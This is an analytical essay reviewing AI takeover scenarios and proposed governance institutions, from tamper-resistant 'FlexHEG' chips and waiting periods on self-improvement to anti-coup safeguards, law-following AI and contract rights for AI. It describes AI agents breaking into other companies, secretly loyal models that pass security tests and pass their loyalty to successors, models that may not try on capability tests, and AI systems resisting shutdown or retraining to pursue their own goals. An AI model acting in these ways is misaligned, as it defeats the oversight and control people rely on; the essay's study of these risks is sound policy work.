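Writing the story forced Veld to answer questions that a general proposal can avoid, such as how anyone would enforce a treaty between AI powers before the inspection technology is ready. He needed a measure that would work in January 2028, and the one he came up with throws the world economy into disarray. He notes that even the later measures succeed only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.

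Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it protected the interests of many nations. Both "ran into various problems". He does not know whether those problems reflect the world or the limits of his imagination, and he had borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. One writer's failure to find another ending is weak evidence that none exists, but it suggests that proposals for a lasting balance most need to explain in detail what would hold the strongest party to its promises.

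Veld also expects a close race to make each company more reluctant to slow down, but this hardly affects his plot, because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. Early release matters more, since it shows the public what AI can do and leads to closer oversight. One reader objected that people would soon forget four deaths in a hospital, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change policy. Events in 2026 partly support Veld. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without killing anyone, yet OpenAI later paused its work twice and California sued.

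A close race also produces more varied models, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and at least one is misaligned. Veld is unsure which would prevail. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and is more likely to have human help, while a misaligned one can break laws without asking permission and concentrate on whatever kind of attack is hardest to stop. Variety would therefore be more dangerous if, for example, biological weapons were much easier to make than to defend against.

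None of this shows how likely the story is. Veld thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

A long story can also seem more likely than it is. If a plot has ten uncertain turns and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has an 11% chance of happening. Detail makes a scenario easier to picture and criticise, but each added detail could turn out differently.

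### Tabletop exercises

Kokotajlo took the plot seriously anyway, because sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens "quite often" in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. In these exercises, people play governments, companies or AI systems, and an organiser decides the results of their moves. His remark leaves out how many exercises there were, who played and how the organisers judged the moves, so it cannot support an estimate of how often a real crisis would end in a treaty.

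Better records would help only to a limited extent. If six out of ten exercises ended in a treaty, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 26% to 88%. Even a precise rate would depend on who played and who organised the exercises. People who volunteer for an exercise about AI risk may be more willing to sign a treaty than a president who has promised voters to beat China.

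Exercises, like the experiments on AI agents, would be more informative if they compared groups under different conditions. An organiser could run the same crisis many times, giving half the groups a reliable way to inspect data centres and the other half none. If the groups with inspections signed far more treaties, that would be evidence that inspection makes treaties more likely, even if all the groups were more peaceful than real governments.

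### Why a stronger power might leave people something

Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave Earth alone because they have little interest in it. People might need other protection from AI systems that wanted the land and energy that people use. Native American history offers a partial comparison. The tribes lost their wars against European settlers and the settlers' descendants, but many still have land and some self-government.

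Some of those who defeated Native Americans thought it was wrong to destroy them. The remaining land was also not worth taking by force. Today, a government that stripped Native Americans of their rights would alarm other minorities, who might expect to be next. Groups that care little for each other can still defend a common set of rights because each relies on it.

Misaligned AI systems might have no moral objections to attacking people, and people would become less able to deter an attack as AI took over more of the economy and the armed forces. The shared interest in rights could last longer, but only if there are many AI systems with different goals. If thousands of separate systems each owned property, they might all want courts, which people could use too. Three or four groups of identical copies could instead settle their disputes by treaty and would need no laws to protect minorities.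 Having few factions makes peace easier to negotiate but could leave people with fewer allies.

The comparison also helps explain why governments in Veld's scenario accept an AI they distrust. Native leaders knew that Europeans threatened their independence, but some still sought British or French help against a local enemy, because the enemy could do the same. Each alliance made sense to the leader who entered it, but together the alliances gave Europeans control of the continent.

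### Slower and more ordinary futures

Veld's scenario assumes a fast takeoff and follows a single path. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios. They differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. Each has two endings, to show how much depends on later decisions.

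In "Big AI", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, five American companies dominate the market with agents that still need human supervision. In one ending, the United States bans the open release of the largest models, but Europe keeps developing its own and a European company catches up on most popular tasks. The American companies object to European rules, but only one leaves. In the other ending, an American order also stops cloud providers abroad from hosting the training of large open models. The companies quietly divide the world market among themselves. They respond to European regulation by pausing their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential systems running.

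Neither ending involves an AI rebellion or military action. The main difference for Europeans is whether they have another AI supplier. Being able to switch to a slightly worse model can give the public leverage, which they can lose if the factions reach a peaceful understanding.

"Plateau" describes the opposite danger, in which too many people have powerful AI for any agreement between leaders to cover them. In its darker ending, outsiders remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and criminals use it to attack businesses and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then pass similar laws against publishing the largest models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The scenario's forecast that AI progress would stall by late 2026 was wrong, but its warning about released models does not depend on it.

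In "Diplomacy", a safety scare leads governments to coordinate a pause. In the better of its two endings, a worldwide licensing system makes AI safe and useful and largely keeps the peace, but a few licensed companies corner the market and the public comes to depend on them. In the other, trust breaks down and great powers come into conflict over AI safety.

The Centre for Future Generations designed these stories mainly to help policymakers test their plans. The British government uses scenarios in a similar way, and its 2023 *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* states that its five scenarios "are not predictions". In 2026 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) updated them with five new scenarios built from six major uncertainties. It left out any policy intervention so that officials could add a policy and consider what would change. Even if each uncertainty could turn out in only two ways,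 there would be 64 combinations. Testing a policy against five scenarios can show that it fails in some of them, but not in what proportion of all the combinations it would work.

### How few people might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

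The figure would be lower for anyone who doubts those assumptions. If superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then had a 50% chance of being solved, this danger would account for about 9% of all possible futures. Many of the other futures would include the misaligned systems that the essay excludes.

Heads of government gain control in most of the cases that make up the 23%. In the first of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the second, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A partnership with the head of government removes that obstacle, since the person best placed to stop the company is helping it.

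The low figure for companies depends on governments noticing in time. In the dispute over cryptography research, the National Security Agency relied on OpenAI and Anthropic to report what their models had found. A company that kept its best model secret during a fast takeoff might give its government little warning. Veld's scenario raises a similar doubt about autocracies. In it, China closes most of its gap with the United States by stealing American models, and a six-month lead offers less protection if a rival can close it overnight.

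A balance of power would not necessarily prevent this outcome. If four rival states were each ruled by five people, twenty people would control the future. The first of the two largest routes could end the balance, but the second, in which a leader and a company take over one country, could leave its rivals as strong as before. The 23% is therefore an estimate of how likely most people are to lose control, and is little help in predicting whether the factions would stay at peace.

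The essay describes its ranges as wide. They combine intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates, so the model can make the author's guesses consistent but adds no independent evidence. Small differences in such guesses can greatly change the result. A route with three steps, each with a 50% chance, has a 12.5% chance of happening. At 40% per step, the chance would be about 6%, and at 60% it would be about 22%.

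Nobody can check a forecast about who controls the distant future soon enough to learn from it. But forecasters could also predict early steps, such as whether a Chinese model will lead the independent rankings by the end of 2028, or whether a government will take direct control of an AI company. People could then give more weight to the forecasters whose shorter-term predictions were accurate.

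## Institutions proposed to hold the balance and keep humans in control

The peace in Veld's scenario depends on an AI that three other AI systems build to enforce their treaty. Researchers, company leaders and governments have proposed less drastic ways to hold rivals to their promises and keep people in charge. Their proposals address four risks: power may shift so suddenly that no bargain survives, a party may cheat on an agreement, a faction's leaders may use AI to escape every check on them, and people in general may lose the leverage that makes AI systems and their owners take account of them.

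### Chips that report on themselves

Checking that a rival is limiting its AI training could expose the rival's military and commercial secrets. A neutral inspector could protect those secrets, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers trusted. Their paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposes building the inspector into AI chips instead. They call this technology a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

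Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could record what the chip did and sign the record with a secret key. The processors in a large data centre could combine their records into one statement, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing, without giving the exact figure. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its key and could no longer sign anything. The chip could also disable itself permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source, so every government could search it for hidden weaknesses.

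The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report. It might halt a training run when the model passed a limit in a capability test, or block a large run until several states had approved it. Either the chip's owner or a group of states could set these rules. Chips would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, to keep working, so the rules could change along with the technology.

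The number of states that must agree matters a great deal. Suppose five states vote on each large training run. Each state independently has a 90% chance of approving a safe run and, because of error or bribery, a 20% chance of approving a dangerous one.

| Votes needed | Chance that a safe run goes ahead | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
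| Five of five | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring all five votes stops nearly every dangerous training run, but it also lets each state veto its rivals' legitimate work. Requiring only three creates the danger seen in the coalition model, where any three of five equal factions could expel the other two. Three states that controlled the updates could withhold them from the other two and shut down much of those states' AI within three months. A treaty could let four states approve a training run but require all five to change the rules or withhold an update. Petrie and colleagues also consider always allowing chips to run certain workloads, which could protect hospitals and ordinary businesses.

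FlexHEGs would mainly prevent cheating. Joint approval would also limit sudden shifts in power, because no state could begin a decisive project without its rivals' consent. Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to do the same, but relies on threats of sabotage that could start a war.

No one has built a FlexHEG that could resist a determined government. An attacker who extracted a working key could make a chip sign false statements that every other state would rely on. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version of the technology is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. They hoped American export controls would create demand for secure chips, but in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the main set of regulations they cited.

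Chips already in use would also lack the enclosures, but this problem would shrink with time. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, those chips would supply only about 6% of it four years after the rule took effect. But better algorithms would let them do more each year, so an agreement might have to lower its computing limits or buy the chips back.

Sealed chips could prove that a model had taken a test, but proving that it had tried to do well is a very difficult open problem, according to Petrie and colleagues. An agreement to limit computing would therefore be easier to verify than one to limit what AI can do.

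### Sharing access to models and computing

The same hardware could let a leading state share its AI without giving away the technology. The leader would install its model on sealed chips in a rival's data centre. The rival could use the model in private but could not copy it, change it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. This would ease the commitment problem, because the rival would already have the benefit rather than having to trust a promise to share later.

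Suppose a new model would shift the odds of winning a war by 10 percentage points, but sharing it would reduce the shift to 5. In the earlier example of preventive war, a shift of about 7 points triggers an attack, so sharing the model would bring the shift below that threshold.

Factions could also agree on how many chips each may have. The United States starts far ahead of China, so to reach equality, either the United States would have to give up that lead or China would have to be free to buy or make many more chips.

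A rival that accepted a sealed model would rely on something it could not open, and the model might secretly serve its maker. The rival's own experts could test it inside the enclosure, but their tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Access to one model also would not enable the rival to build the next one, so the rival would depend on the leader to keep sharing. The chips would enforce the terms once a model was in place, but nothing in the hardware would force the leader to share its next model.

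### A speed limit in American law

Congress could act before such chips are widespread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) described them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

- Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
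- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use through a defined legal process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

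The speed limit could take the form of a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for its own models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of AI self-improvement a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait.

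But research would continue during the wait, using the best model already in service. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had argued in September that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

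The delay depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If each makes research 20% faster, researchers using the old model for 60 days would do as much as they could have done in 50 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back by 10 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set them back by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when takeoff is fast, which suits its purpose of preventing sudden shifts in power. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

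Some critics want far more. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants companies to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he points out that if self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so a domestic law alone could not provide enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to.

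Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from China, blocking its remote access to data centres, improving security and stopping Chinese companies from training models on American models' outputs. The four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's result would still use up about two-thirds of American companies' late-October lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, unless Chinese progress slowed too.

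In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier plan because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law would take the decision away from Anthropic, but the company could still influence its wording. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic draft would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model. That threshold might cover a cyberattack or an engineered disease, but it would miss a slow loss of public influence, which might never produce a single event on that scale.

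Under Amodei's November principles, a court or a state government could act if the federal government was negligent or too close to a company. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

Congress may not pass the law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly asked companies to negotiate a joint limit themselves and let third parties verify it, because legislation might come too late. Amodei warns against relying on voluntary rules, because one company that broke them could endanger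 everyone.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to reach agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. And the public should have reason to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

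These guardrails cover human control more directly than most arms agreements would, but the announcement does not specify who would punish a government that ignored them. The first guardrail also requires something nobody can yet guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

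An agreement without penalties can still help if the race is a trust game. Suppose shared standards and incident reports raised a government's confidence in its rival's restraint from 60% to 80%, past the 75% that Skyrms's payoffs require. The government would then choose restraint too, without being forced. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same increase in confidence would not change its policy.

The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and Britain has offered its expertise to other countries. Governments could later write those standards into binding treaties or the rules on sealed chips. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help both governments tell an accident from an attack.

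### Preventing coups that need no soldiers

None of these agreements would stop a government from using AI against its own people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A coup today needs willing soldiers and officials. AI could remove that need in three ways.

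A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Alternatively, the head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that would pass security tests, enter the armed forces and later turn on the government. The company's leader would not need human accomplices, because obedient AI systems working as researchers could build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later ones. Finally, a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

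Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Using several suppliers makes it less likely that all of an army's AI systems are secretly loyal to someone else, but more likely that at least one is. If each of three suppliers had an independent 5% chance of selling the army a disloyal system, the chance of at least one disloyal system would be 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. The chance that all three systems were disloyal would be about 1 in 8,000, and even then they might serve different people. As with the rival armed forces that De Bruin studied, using several suppliers is worthwhile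 only if the loyal systems would resist the disloyal one.

A law could also require legislators to approve major government uses of AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* compares this to the US Senate's confirmation of senior officials. An AI workforce could lack the independence of the soldiers and civil servants it replaced, so Congress would examine it before it was deployed. A Congress controlled by the president's party might approve almost anything, but the vote would at least force the president to reveal the plan. AI systems also change much more often than cabinet members do, so the law could require a new vote after any important change to a system's instructions.

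The leaders these rules would restrain can often block them, so the best time to adopt them is early, while company heads and politicians still fear that a rival might gain control. For example, a president who expects to lose the next election has a reason to limit what the next president can do with an AI army.

### Selling every model and obeying the law

Cotra proposes two rules to apply if one company pulls far ahead. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and have internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. An outside party would verify compliance with both rules.

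The sales rule would prevent a company from keeping a superhuman workforce to itself. Rivals and governments could buy the same AI and use it to defend themselves, so a company's lead would give it less power over everyone else. But the rule would also put dangerous abilities on the market. A company that found its new model could hack into banks would have to sell it or stop using it, even for security research.

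Selling a weaker version with more safeguards would restore the inequality the rule is meant to remove. A compromise would be to sell the full version only to buyers that regulators had vetted, including competitors, other branches of government and allied states. The law would also have to cover prices and computing power, because a company could otherwise comply with the rule while running a million copies for itself and selling its rivals enough capacity for only a thousand.

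One of Cotra's readers thought it more likely that the government would partly or completely take over AI companies and decide what their models should value. In that case the companies would no longer be the main danger, and it would matter more whether the AI obeyed the law when the president did not.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their owners order them to, and that the law should place duties on the agents directly. Otherwise, owners could use fully obedient AIs to commit crimes. An army of law-following AIs, for example, would refuse to arrest judges or cancel an election. Courts would interpret the law, and auditors would check how the agents were trained.

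Laws can be unjust, and leaders can change them. Louisiana removed most Black voters from its rolls largely through a new state constitution, which a law-abiding civil service would have put into effect. In a dictatorship, law-following AI could enforce the dictator's decrees more reliably than human officials would. The AI also could not always tell what the law required, since lawyers often disagree about it.

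Law-following AI would still be useful where courts and elections work. Leaders would have to change the law openly before they could use AI to abuse their power, which would give opponents time to respond. Legislators could also write some protections, such as regular elections, into laws that one party cannot easily repeal. But law-following AI would preserve the distribution of legal power that existed when it arrived. It would give people no new leverage if most of their representatives stopped listening to them.

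### Contracts and property for AI

Rules on companies and governments assume that someone can still direct the AI. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), consider AI systems that have their own goals and might fight for them. Under current law, people can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, and it cannot own anything. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to disable each other.

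One proposal is to give AI the basic economic rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. An AI could then earn money by working for people and spend it on its own goals. Each transaction would be small, so neither side would risk much by trusting the other once. If they fought, both would lose many future trades. The proposal's supporters think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for peace because it would not create anything to trade.

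Suppose an AI could gain 30 by attacking people, while trade is worth 2 a year to it. If it values each year at 95% of the one before, trade is worth 40 in total and peace is the better choice. If trade became worth less than 1.5 a year, the AI would do better to attack. Contract rights therefore help keep the peace only while people have enough to offer in trade, and Mohseni's model suggests that they could stop having enough as AI becomes independent of human work.

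Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on comparative advantage, as does Noah Smith's case for lasting human jobs. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to keep people as well off as before, which is a weakness in both arguments. Letting AI systems own property could also make humans lose leverage faster, since systems that earned more than they spent would gradually own more of the economy. Governments could slow this by taxing AI wealth or limiting what AI may own, but an AI that expected heavy taxes would have less to gain from peace.

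Human courts would enforce the contracts at first. Later, AI systems with different goals might support the courts to protect their property from one another. People could use the same courts, but only as long as the AI systems saw no benefit in excluding them.

### AI as a separate power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes making AI part of a constitutional system of checks and balances. It distinguishes four "societal actors": people, the state, enterprises and AI. It also distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power concerns what people know, and narrative power concerns the stories through which they understand events.

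Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a federal system with many centres of authority, in which each of the four actors can check the others. They treat AI as a separate actor because AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see, often with little human involvement. This argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious or should count as a legal person. Regulators who see AI only as a product tend to ask whether each use is safe, and so may miss the power that builds up across many uses.

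This plan is the only one here designed for human leverage as a whole, since it covers both the kinds of power people still have and what could restore the balance. Because it has no single enforcer, it is harder to capture but also harder to put into practice. It assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it has little to offer people in an autocracy.

Separation of powers works when each branch has its own interests and resources. If a company trains and runs an AI system, the two are not really separate, and a system of four actors could let the company act as two of them. Executives might also blame the AI for their own decisions. Treating AI as a separate power makes more sense if its owners cannot secretly direct it, so this plan also needs the audits and controls that Cotra, and Davidson and colleagues, call for.

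### Equal rivals and time for safety

Cotra warns that measures that keep factions evenly matched also remove the lead that a careful faction could use to work on safety. Amodei's export controls and Lifland's fallback plan both try to preserve an American lead, while shared models, shared computing and Cotra's sales rule would all shrink the lead of whoever is ahead.

Suppose researchers need 24 extra months to make the next generation of AI safe. A country with a six-month lead can give them six before its rival catches up, and a country with no lead cannot give them any. An agreement that slowed both countries could give them all 24 in either case. The closer the rivals are, the more they need to verify compliance with the agreement, because neither has time to spare if the other cheats.

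The order of the steps therefore matters. If factions shared their models before they could verify a slowdown, they would race more closely and have less time for safety. Verifying first would let them share access later without losing that time. Until verification is possible, a modest American lead may be useful if American companies use it to work on safety, although China would have good reason to doubt that they would.

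### An enforcer that becomes the single power

An enforcer that can stop the strongest faction can probably stop all the others too. A body that controlled the updates to every AI chip could disable a country's research, and later its hospitals and air defences. It would be close to the singleton that a balance of power is meant to avoid. As Mohseni's model suggests, whoever controlled the chips would hold the leverage over AI, and the public might not be among them.

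The same danger exists inside countries, where a government that can block training runs can threaten a company until it drops its objections to mass surveillance. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for refusing to allow such uses. The defined legal process Amodei proposes would help if independent courts could overturn a decision before the company had to give in.

An enforcer is less dangerous if it can stop AI projects but cannot direct them, and if it has no large AI projects of its own. An enforcer with its own projects could halt everyone else's work while continuing its own. Splitting the enforcer's powers would also help. One body could inspect, another could judge violations, and a group of states could hold the keys needed to disable chips. But each extra step would slow the response, and during a fast takeoff a delay of a few months could give a cheater a decisive advantage.

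Such an enforcer could pause chips automatically for a short time and require a vote to keep them off. For example, two of five states might be able to halt a suspicious training run for 30 days, but extending the halt would require four. A false alarm would then delay the run by a month, and a small group could not disable a rival for long if the treaty also barred the group from renewing the halt without new evidence.

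The table compares the designs on the four failures. Few of them do much about the loss of human leverage.

| Design | Sudden power shifts | Cheating | Capture by leaders | Loss of human leverage | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant chips | Helps if rivals must approve large runs | Helps a great deal if the hardware is secure | Could worsen it if few people control the rules | Little effect | The chips, under rules that owners or states set |
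| Shared models and computing | Helps while sharing continues | Little effect | Helps if courts and opponents also get access | Little effect | The chips, but only after the leader agrees to share |
| Amodei's five principles | Helps within the United States | Helps at home but not abroad | Helps somewhat, through outside evaluators | Little effect | Federal government, with states and courts |
| Manchester Compact | Little effect | Helps if inspections follow | Little effect | States the aim of human control without a mechanism | None named |
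| Safeguards against coups | Little effect | Little effect between states | Helps a great deal if adopted early | Helps keep some human officials' consent necessary | Legislatures, auditors and rival suppliers |
| Selling every internal model | Helps, but spreads dangerous abilities | Little effect | Helps against company leaders | Little effect | Outside verifier |
| Law-following AI | Little effect | Helps if treaties become domestic law | Helps until leaders change the law | Preserves existing legal rights | Courts and auditors |
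| Contract and property rights for AI | Little effect | Helps with small trades between humans and AI | Little effect | Helps only while AI gains from trade | Courts |
| Four-way separation of powers | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if AI is independent of its owners | Helps if people keep power of their own | Each actor checks the others |
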